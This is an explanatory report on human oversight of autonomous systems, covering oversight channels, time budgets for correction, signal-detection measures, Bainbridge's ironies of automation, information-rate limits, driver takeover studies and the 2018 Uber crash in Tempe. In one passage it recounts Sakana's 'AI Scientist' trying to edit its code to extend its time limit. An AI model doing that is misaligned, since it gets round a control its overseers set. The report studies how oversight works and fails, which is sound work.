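# Human oversight of autonomous AI systems: the channels people can use and how reliably each one steers

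## What an oversight channel has to do

Human oversight of an autonomous system means noticing what the system does wrong and correcting it. These systems act without a person directing each step, and they range from factory robots and self-driving cars to programs that sort mail or write software. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as supervision by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's operation or its effects. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires oversight for high-risk AI systems, but requiring it does not make it effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that an organisation can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates only the appearance of control.

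An *autonomous system* is a machine or program that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person directing each one. An *AI agent* is an autonomous system that runs on a language model (a program that learned to produce text and code from very large amounts of both) and acts through software tools such as a browser or a mail account. Software that only completes a line of code is not an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about overseeing agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and counted only software that plans and acts towards a user's goal on its own. As Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*, someone who uses an agent therefore lets it decide how to do the work as well as do it. Errors can enter when the agent interprets the goal, plans how to reach it, or carries out the plan.

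The *supervisor* is the person responsible for noticing and correcting those errors, and is often also the user. Gaube and colleagues treat supervisor and user as roles that one person can hold at once. For example, a radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool is its user, and also acts as its supervisor when overriding a false finding.

An *oversight channel* carries information to the supervisor, the supervisor's input to the system, or both. Gaube and colleagues call the first direction monitoring, which gives the supervisor knowledge, and the second intervention, which gives the supervisor influence over events. A dashboard provides only monitoring, and an emergency stop provides only intervention. An *approval prompt*, which asks the supervisor to allow or refuse one action before it runs, provides both, though it may describe the action poorly and accept only a yes or a no.

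### The steps of a correction

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to tidy her mailbox by archiving old newsletters and deleting advertising. The agent treats every message from an automated sender as advertising and starts deleting invoices and a notice of a court hearing. (Something similar has happened to at least one real user.) To save the rest of her mail, she has to notice the deletions, understand that they are wrong, decide to act, have the authority to act, and get her input to the agent in time to make a difference.

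A person can notice a problem only if some sign of it is visible. The agent may display nothing except a line reading "tidying", or it may display everything, which can be just as bad. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Anyone who wanted to check their steps faced a log of 7,230 words. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether information is available and whether a person detects it, since someone can miss a cue that is on the screen.

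The user must then understand what she sees. Deleting a message from a "no-reply" address looks correct to anyone who does not know that the court sends its notices from one. Even after she understands, she may hesitate, because most of the agent's deletions are right, stopping the agent takes time, and it may have a reason. Sterz and colleagues list self-control and fitting intentions as requirements here, and designers easily forget both. A supervisor lacks self-control if her job is so dull that her mind wanders, and she lacks fitting intentions if she does not much care whether the harm happens.

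A person overseeing an agent may lack the authority to stop it for ordinary reasons. If a company owns the mailbox and only an administrator can revoke the agent's access, an assistant who sees everything going wrong can only phone for help.

Finally, the input has to take effect. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work. A time limit can also turn out to be a pseudo-option. When Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a program for automating research, some experiments ran past the time limit, and Passi and Singh recount that the program tried to edit the code to extend it. A working control can also be used too late. The agent in the mailbox may already have sent the mail server a queue of deletions that will run even if the agent stops.

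The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of an error and the last moment anyone can prevent its harm. It depends on the agent's surroundings as much as on the agent. The user has seconds if the server erases messages at once, but a month if it keeps deleted mail for thirty days, unless the hearing takes place first.

No step makes up for the failure of another. If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole correction succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A better stop button can therefore do little for a user who has not seen the deletions. Passi and Singh observe that the agents they studied mostly offer ways to intervene but do little to help users know and observe what they need to first, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

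### Before, during and after the action

A person can intervene before each action, while the system runs, or after it finishes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common names for some of these positions. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

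The practical difference is what happens if the person does nothing. An agent that must ask before each deletion waits, so the mail is safe while the user is at lunch, but the user must decide on every message. An agent under live supervision carries on, so the supervisor's inattention has the same effect as her consent. Live supervision requires far fewer decisions than approval, but the supervisor needs some signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one. Checking afterwards gives the person time and the whole picture, but it is a poor safeguard for anything irreversible because the deletion has already happened and the person can only repair it.

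Oversight after an error can still prevent the next one. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which catches a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers look at many outputs together and retrain or redesign the system. Oversight can also begin before the agent starts. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues set limits in advance and revised plans with the agent, as well as watching it run and reviewing the result.

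### Measures, and two habits of mind

The *detection rate* is the share of real errors that the supervisor or an automatic monitor catches. It means little without the *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct actions that they flag or block. For example, a user who refuses every email deletion has a perfect detection rate but also blocks every correct deletion.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which language models play the overseers, uses the same two measures (it calls the detection rate the hit rate) and derives two more from signal detection theory, the psychology of telling a signal from noise. With H for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, the standard formulas are:

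- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the overseer tells errors from correct actions, and the criterion is how much evidence the overseer requires before rejecting an action. Someone who catches 90% of errors with 10% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.6. If she becomes more suspicious but no more perceptive, she might catch 96% with 21% false alarms, and her d′ would be the same. A higher detection rate alone therefore doesn't prove that oversight has improved. *Beyond Accuracy* also records whether an overseer that rejects an error names the actual fault, because a generally suspicious overseer will sometimes be right by chance.

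The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are errors, and it affects how often an alarm is correct. Suppose a supervisor oversees 1,000 actions with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 100 of the actions are wrong, she stops 90 errors and 90 correct actions. If only 10 are wrong, she stops 9 errors and 99 correct actions, so eleven of every twelve interruptions are unnecessary. As the system makes fewer errors, a larger share of interruptions becomes unnecessary unless the false-alarm rate also falls.

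*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes with too little scrutiny. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not report it. For example, the agent's summary mentions no difficulty, so the user never opens the trash folder. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice. For example, the agent marks forty messages "safe to delete" and the user confirms, although one is from her landlord. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability, so designers may be able to reduce it.

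*Habituation* is the decline in attention to a prompt or alarm as it is repeated. The term comes from research on animals and people. The standard definition, which the review *Habituation to pain* traces to Rankin and colleagues (2009), excludes declines caused by tired muscles or dulled senses, so even a well-rested supervisor can habituate. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* lists the main features: the response falls with repetition, partly recovers after a pause, and falls faster when the stimulus is weak or comes at short intervals. If this carries over to software, a small grey box that appears every few seconds is close to the worst design for a prompt. A supervisor may also approve requests quickly out of confidence in the system, but habituation comes from the number of requests.

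### Supervisory control and Bainbridge's ironies

The study of human oversight developed in power stations and cockpits, long before language models. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan compared the operator of an automated machine to a manager who gives general directives to a staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summaries. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea under the name *supervisory control*. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) uses the term in a strict sense to mean that people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself controls the process through sensors and effectors. Its simplest case is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button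 to reverse the automatic closing.

The supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Small adjustments happen during monitoring, almost without delay. An intervention takes longer to lead to new instructions, and lessons change the plans only slowly. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. Levels of automation also come from this tradition. A Taylor & Francis overview credits Sheridan and Verplank (1978) with a ten-level scale from fully manual to fully automatic.

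The most important feature of the staff analogy is that the supervisor sees and acts through the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy note that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything in the system at once. What the supervisor knows about the work therefore depends on how the computer summarises it.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic case against relying on such a supervisor in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer's own errors then cause problems, and the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

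Both remaining tasks are harder than the job they replace. Physical skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may, when taking over, make the process oscillate around its target, as a beginner would. Knowledge of the process fades too, and it develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Someone who was not in control also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one. Takeovers usually happen when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than average.

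Human monitoring is also unreliable. Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms must therefore detect problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

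Her deeper objection, that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", would hold even for a tireless operator. The computer is used because it makes decisions better than the operator can, or faster and with more information. The operator cannot check in real time that it follows its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, it is unclear why anyone should prefer it to the computer's when the two disagree.

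Bainbridge favored keeping people in the control room and having them practice on simulators or, where feasible, take manual control for a short period each shift. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, she recommended making it automatic. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued that nobody should build the plant. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

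The paper reports no experiment of its own, and its cases are process plants and aircraft, but later papers have applied its argument to newer technology. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) examines three later domains to see where the ironies persist. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies them to AI agents and argues that continued use erodes the judgement that oversight requires. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence concerns chatbots and essay writing rather than the supervision of agents. A mail agent can also usually wait while its supervisor thinks, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. Bainbridge held that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, so how well a channel works depends heavily on whether it gives them time.

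### The seven channels

Six of these channels are in everyday use, and the last belongs mostly to the laboratory.

| Channel | What the person sees | What the person can send | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over the controls | The road, the plant or the screen, directly or through displays | Continuous steering, or clicks and keystrokes in the system's place | At once, when the person has the controls and a current picture of the situation |
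| Stopping the system | Whatever raised the alarm; the stop control itself shows little | A single command to halt | As soon as the system obeys; actions already under way may still finish |
| Approving actions before they run | A description of one proposed action | Permission or refusal, sometimes with a comment | Before the action, because the system waits |
| Reviewing finished work | The result, and perhaps a record of the steps | Acceptance, rejection, repairs or a request to start again | After the action; it can undo only what is reversible |
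| Watching live signals and alarms | Dashboards, running logs, warnings | Nothing, without the help of another channel | As fast as the person reacts and the other channel works |
| Steering by instruction, correction and rating | Plans, replies and samples of behaviour | Goals, limits, corrections in words, scores | Instructions act when the system next reads them; ratings usually act only after further training |
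| Reading brain and body signals | The system's behaviour as it happens | An involuntary response, such as an error-related potential (a change in the brain's electrical activity after the person perceives an error) | The response takes a fraction of a second; a computer must then recognise it |

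## Working out how much time and information the supervisor must supply

Before choosing a channel, a designer should check whether any person could use it in time. Every step of a correction takes time, and the total has to fit inside the time budget, *T*:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(transmit) + t(take effect) < T

Transmission covers everything between the decision and the moment the system receives it, such as moving a foot to a pedal. If an assistant has to phone an administrator to cut off an agent's access, the phone call counts as transmission.

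Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h and has not begun to brake for a truck standing 100 m ahead. With firm braking (7 m/s²) it needs 55 m to stop, so the brakes must be working within the next 45 m, which the car covers in 1.6 seconds. In the software example, the mail agent discussed earlier deletes two messages a second, and the server erases them immediately. The first wrong deletion is the 60th message and the court notice is the 600th, so the user has 270 seconds after the first mistake to stop the agent before it deletes the notice. She checks the agent's log every ten minutes, so it takes five minutes on average before she sees the mistake. The times for the individual steps below are illustrative assumptions.

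| Step | Car | Mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.5 s | 300 s |
| Understanding | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Deciding | 0.3 s | 20 s |
| Transmitting | 0.3 s | 10 s |
| Taking effect | 0.2 s | 30 s (60 deletions already in the queue) |
| Total | 1.8 s | 420 s |
| Time budget | 1.6 s | 270 s |

Both arrangements fail, but they need different fixes. The mail user loses most of her time before she notices a problem. An alert that brought her to the log within 30 seconds would cut the total to 150 seconds, while a faster stop button would save at most ten seconds. If the server kept deleted mail for thirty days, she would not need to change anything else.

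The driver has no such slack. He brakes only 0.2 seconds too late, but the car hits the truck at about 30 km/h. The assumed times are for a driver who is watching the road, and one who has to look up from a phone needs longer. It is better to give the driver more time. At 80 km/h, the same car has 2.9 seconds before it must brake.

If the average total only just fits the budget, the correction will often come too late, so the sum should use slow but realistic times. For the mail user, that means assuming they take ten minutes to notice.

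No design can remove all of this time. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, had eleven people follow a moving target with a joystick and estimated the delay between what they saw and how their hands responded. It was about 230 to 270 milliseconds for ten of them and about 380 for the other. All eleven were already watching, had the joystick in hand and knew what to do with it, so a quarter of a second is a sensible minimum for every step up to and including transmission when a person corrects continuously by sight.

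Having more options also slows a decision. In a 1952 experiment that Lam and Zénon recount, Hick found that reaction time rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of choices. A choice between two equally likely options takes one *bit* of information, and a choice among eight takes three. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey of human information rates by Zheng and Meister (2024), puts choice-reaction experiments at about 5 bits per second. At that rate each doubling of the options adds about 0.2 seconds, so a driver choosing among eight equally likely responses would need 0.4 seconds more than one choosing between two, which is a quarter of the car's whole time budget.

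### Enough different responses

It would be tempting to conclude that a supervisor should have as few options as possible. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), gave the reason against it in the 1950s. His *law of requisite variety* concerns a regulator, which is anything that tries to keep an outcome steady against disturbances. If there are D possible disturbances, each of which needs its own response, and the regulator has only R responses, then at least D/R different outcomes remain possible. In bits:

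variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Suppose the mail agent can go wrong in eight ways, each needing a different correction, and the user has two buttons, "continue" and "stop". She can reduce the eight outcomes to four at best, however quick and attentive she is. She also has to know which error has occurred. Even with eight buttons, she couldn't choose the right one if her display showed only that something was wrong.

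A stop button often does better than this because many errors share the same remedy. For example, stopping a mail agent is an acceptable response to almost anything it does wrong. But stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous, so its supervisor needs at least to be able to steer it as well.

### Information that arrives fast enough

Ashby's law, in this simple form, covers a single occasion. Many systems go on drifting while the supervisor responds, and for these the *data-rate theorem* of control theory gives a minimum rate of information. It applies to *unstable* systems, in which a small deviation grows unless something corrects it. If each time step multiplies the deviation by a growth factor λ, the feedback must carry more than log₂ λ bits per step. When a system can deviate in several independent ways, the minimum is the sum over those that grow:

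R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, for all |λᵢ| ≥ 1

Several groups proved versions of this result, at first for systems without disturbances. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with more general results. Nair and Evans studied systems subject to continual random noise in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (2005).

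A deviation that doubles at every step shows why. Suppose the controller knows only that an object lies somewhere in a strip 8 cm wide. One bit of feedback reveals which half it is in, which narrows the strip to 4 cm, but the strip doubles back to 8 cm by the next step, so one bit per step only keeps the uncertainty constant. Two bits narrow the strip to 2 cm, which grows back to only 4 cm, so the uncertainty shrinks over time. In general, R bits per step divide the strip's width by 2ᴿ while the system multiplies it by λ, so control requires 2ᴿ > λ. A stronger motor does not help, because pushing the object moves the strip without narrowing it.

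If every step also adds a fresh disturbance of width d, the strip settles at a width of d / (1 − λ/2ᴿ). With λ = 2 and two bits per step, this is 2d. As the rate falls towards one bit per step, the width grows without limit. A channel with a rate just above the minimum therefore keeps the system bounded but controls it badly.

### Balancing a pole

A pole balanced upright on a person's hand, with nearly all its weight at the top, tips according to θ″ = (g/L)θ while it is close to upright and the hand is still. Here θ is the pole's angle from vertical, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and L is the pole's length. Part of the deviation shrinks and needs no feedback, while the rest grows like eᵃᵗ, with a = √(g/L). The minimum feedback rate is a/ln 2 bits per second, which is the number of times the growing part doubles in a second.

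For a 1 m pole, a is 3.13 per second and the minimum is about 4.5 bits per second. For a 10 cm pole, a is 9.9 per second and the minimum is about 14 bits per second. The shorter pole falls faster, so its balancer needs more information about it each second.

Zheng and Meister argue that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. They count the different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes the keys. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000, or roughly 2¹⁰, different strings of letters in the next second. People seem to take in information about as slowly. A champion who inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds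 and then solved it blindfolded had to memorise one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, at about 12 bits per second.

According to the pole formula, a person processing 10 bits per second could balance poles no shorter than about 20 cm. That limit is too precise to base a design on, partly because the figure of 10 is itself uncertain. Zheng and Meister's own table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Estimates also depend heavily on what is counted. For speech, for example, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated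 a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits per second by varying how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it.

Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Those higher rates may apply to the pole, since practised balancing is probably more like walking than like typing.

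Lam and Zénon's joystick task is the closest to the pole. They separated the movements people made by predicting the target from those people made in response to what they had just seen. The responses carried between 1 and 12 bits per second, and the rate rose as the target became harder to predict. This suggests that people supply more information when the task demands it, at least up to a point, so their rate can't be given as a single number.

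Even a firm figure for humans would measure something different from the theorem's minimum, which counts only information about the deviation and assumes ideal coding. A typist's ten bits are about letters, and nobody can redirect all of them to the angle of a pole. Human perception is also noisy, and *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, by Sahai and Mitter, shows that the usual measure of a noisy channel's capacity is not enough to tell whether the channel can stabilise something. The receiver of a text message can wait while errors are corrected, but a mistake about a falling pole grows during the wait. The paper uses a stricter measure, *anytime capacity*, which also takes reliability into account.

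The balancer may fail because of delay even with enough information. In a quarter of a second, the deviation of a 1 m pole roughly doubles, while that of a 10 cm pole grows twelvefold. A standard stability calculation shows that a controller using only the delayed angle and its speed of change can succeed only if a × τ < √2, where a is the deviation's exponential growth rate and τ is the delay. The pole must therefore be longer than gτ²/2, the distance a dropped stone falls during the delay. For a delay of 0.25 seconds, this is 31 cm, well above the 20 cm that the information rate seemed to allow.

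A balancer who predicts the pole's movement can do better, but any error in the prediction also grows during the delay. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) compared two models of how people balance a 90 cm stick. One used delayed measurements and the other predicted ahead to compensate for the delay, but both required an internal model.

Real sticks have their weight spread along their length and fall faster, which raises both limits by half, to about 31 cm for information and 46 cm for delay. *Noise and Financial Stylized Facts* describes an experiment in which six people tried to balance sticks of 39 and 62 cm. After two hours of training, three of them could not keep a stick up for more than 20 seconds. This fits a limit set by delay, but it could equally reflect lack of practice, since the others kept improving over ten days. Adding delay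 on purpose gives a cleaner test. In *Virtual stick balancing*, the experimenters found the shortest simulated stick each person could balance, then added 50 milliseconds of delay and found the shortest again. A designer can use the same method on a remote-control link to learn how much delay its operators can tolerate.

### Sending goals instead of corrections

A motorised cart can keep the pole up by measuring its angle hundreds of times a second and moving to correct it. Deviations then shrink without the person's help, so every growth factor is below 1 and the theorem's sum is zero. The person no longer has to supply information to keep the pole up and can instead say where it should go. Choosing one of eight positions on a table takes three bits, and the choice can arrive several seconds late without harm.

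People's bodies work in much the same way. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes a skilled solver of a Rubik's cube who makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn. Trained movements, touch and the mechanics of the cube convert each choice into fast and precise action. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) makes the general engineering point that combining a fast, less accurate layer with a slow, accurate one can make control both fast and accurate. Zheng and Meister propose applying this to a paralysed person's exoskeleton, which could follow a few spoken commands if it predicted what its wearer was likely to want. These are arguments and proposals, not tests of a person supervising an AI agent.

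If a user had to decide whether to archive or delete each of 4,000 messages, her choices could amount to 4,000 bits. At 10 bits per second, that would take nearly seven minutes of uninterrupted deciding, not counting reading time. Telling the mail agent to "archive old newsletters and delete advertising" takes about 45 characters, which carry perhaps 45 bits and which an expert can type in under five seconds. By Ashby's law, the remaining variety must come from the agent's interpretation of her words, so she steers the agent only as far as that interpretation matches what she meant. Her instruction carries the same 45 bits whether or not the agent knows that courts send notices from "no-reply" addresses, but an agent that doesn't know this might delete a notice as advertising.

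There are two conditions to test, and a system can pass one while failing the other. To find out whether the system stabilises itself, the designer can disturb it in a safe setting and withhold all human input for as long as a supervisor might plausibly be absent. If a gust pushes a lane-keeping car 20 cm sideways, the car should be closer to its line a few seconds later. For an AI agent working on a copy of the data, the designer can plant a false statement in its notes and count the resulting wrong actions after 10 steps and after 100. If they keep multiplying, the agent needs regular correction, however good its instructions were. No simple equation describes how an agent's errors spread, so the data-rate theorem gives no exact rate for this case, but the designer still needs to know whether the errors grow or die out.

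Interpretation needs a separate test because a system can be stable while pursuing the wrong goal. The user could have the agent list what it would do with 300 randomly chosen messages, then compare the list with her own choices. If she finds no disagreement, she can be 95% confident that the agent would mishandle fewer than about 1% of messages like these, which still allows up to 40 mistakes in a mailbox of 4,000. The sample also has only a 7.5% chance of including the one court notice, so she should add awkward cases deliberately.

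Limits that don't depend on the agent's interpretation address some of the problems such a test misses. For example, if the mail server blocks permanent deletion, the block applies however the agent interprets "advertising", and the user has thirty days to find the court notice instead of four and a half minutes.

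## Taking over the controls

Goals and limits leave a machine to work out its own movements. Under direct control a person supplies those movements, and so needs the quick, continuous feedback that balancing a pole requires. One formula describes the ways of arranging this:

u = w × u(person) + (1 − w) × u(machine)

Here u is the command that reaches the wheels or the robot arm, and w is a weight from 0 to 1. In a *takeover*, someone on the spot moves w from 0 to 1, for example by pressing the brake. *Remote driving* and *remote piloting* also set w to 1, but the person's commands travel over a data link. In *shared control*, w stays between 0 and 1, so the person and the machine steer together.

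People can take over from software agents too. The user of a mail agent can pause it and sort the messages herself. If she doesn't pause it, they will both be moving the same messages. Once she has paused it, she has to find out what the agent has already done in the half-sorted mailbox. She has time to do this because the mailbox stays as it is while she looks, whereas the driver of a moving car has only seconds to understand the situation.

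### From the alert to stable control

Engineers sort automated driving into levels. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over immediately. At Level 3 the driver may do something else until the car issues a *takeover request*, usually a sound, vibration or dashboard message.

Suppose the driver is reading when the request to take over comes. She has to hear or feel it, look up at the road, put down what she is holding, and move her hands and feet to the controls. She also has to understand the scene and choose between braking and steering. These steps overlap, so her hands may reach the wheel before she knows what to do with it. Researchers usually measure the time to her first input, which some define as turning the wheel two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. By this measure, a driver who has begun to swerve has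 "taken over", even though stable control comes later.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured take-over time from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first input. The mean of 520 average times from different experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Urgency explains much of that range. When a collision was at most eight seconds away, or the experimenters had told people to react as fast as possible, the mean was 2.25 seconds. In less urgent conditions it was 3.95 seconds, and the longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Fast takeovers under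 pressure sometimes involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

Comparisons within the same study give a better idea of what causes delay:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
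| Any takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone affects a driver's takeover far more than looking at something does. A designer who wants drivers to watch films should therefore at least fix the screen to the car. Drivers also get better at takeovers with practice, which complicates the headline figure. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through several conditions, and often several takeovers, whereas a driver on the road may face her first takeover after months of uneventful trips.

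The average also looks better than it should because it leaves out participants who never reacted and hides the slowest drivers, who are the ones who crash. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the average driver probably slows the slowest ones even more. They declined to name a safe time budget. One earlier review they describe concluded that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another concluded that ten seconds was adequate. Only five of the studies used a real car. Relying on simulators could bias the times in either direction. For example, people may not hurry when they know that a crash can't hurt them.

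Drivers who are supposed to be watching the road also respond late. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator experiment in which participants made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and came closer to a collision when the car was driving than when they drove themselves. Most anticipated hazards when driving manually.

### The distance covered

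A car on a motorway at 120 km/h travels 33 metres every second. Suppose it detects a stationary vehicle 250 metres ahead and issues a takeover request. Suppose also, for illustration, that steering needs another ten seconds to settle after the driver's first input. The table compares a driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to respond with one who takes twice as long.

| | Average driver | Driver twice as slow |
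|---|---|---|
| First input | 2.7 s, 91 m | 5.4 s, 181 m |
| Steering has settled | 12.7 s, 424 m | 15.4 s, 515 m |

Both drivers must handle the emergency while still getting used to controlling the car. With firm braking (7 m/s²), the car needs 79 metres to stop. The average driver has 159 metres left before the stationary vehicle and stops easily. The slower driver has 69 metres left and hits it at about 44 km/h.

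A longer warning helps both of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors, or radio contact between vehicles, over further work on the takeover request.

### Watching without understanding

All of this depends on drivers acting when they see an obstacle, and many do not. In two of the test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars, 2018), 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an object in the road while looking at it.

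*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up and analyses the responses second by second. Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat controlled it. Before the drive, participants learned that the system had limits and might not handle objects in the lane, and that they had to step in when necessary. For 30 minutes the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h without trouble. Participants who looked away for too long received reminders.

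Then the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed either a garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. The participants had already been able to see the object for a few seconds from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. When it reappeared, they had about three seconds left. Their own car did not brake or warn them.

About a third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. All but one of the 76 participants kept their eyes on the road throughout the final two seconds, so looking away in those seconds does not explain the crashes. Most of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised too late, and almost all had expected the car to deal with the object.

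Trust distinguished the drivers who crashed from those who didn't more clearly than anything else. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 participants who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. But participants gave these ratings after the event, so whether they crashed may have influenced their answers.

Volvo also required 30 of the participants to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of them crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who could take their hands off, and the requirement did not significantly change when people steered. The requirement might still help in other situations. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which requiring drivers who ignored visual reminders to keep their hands on the wheel led to more successful interventions when the car drifted out of its lane.

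The 28% is a rough figure because the study had only 76 drivers. The true rate for people like these could plausibly be anywhere between about 19% and 39%. A test track also differs from a road. The participants knew they were in an experiment, and some may have assumed that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous. Even so, the result counts against designs that rely on a person to step in without a warning, because more than a quarter of the drivers failed despite having instructions, reminders and a clear view.

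### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but wasn't looking, and the car gave no useful warning. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the event in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

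| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Travelling at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 1.2 s | The software registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | |
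| 0.2 s | An alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 s | Travelling at 63 km/h | Begins to steer |

The software had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her until it had passed. She then had 0.2 seconds to respond, while the fastest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data was 0.69 seconds.

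Emergency braking even this late would have slowed the car substantially before impact. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software detected the emergency. Full braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut its speed at impact to roughly 28 km/h (ignoring the time the brakes need to build up force). But Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it.

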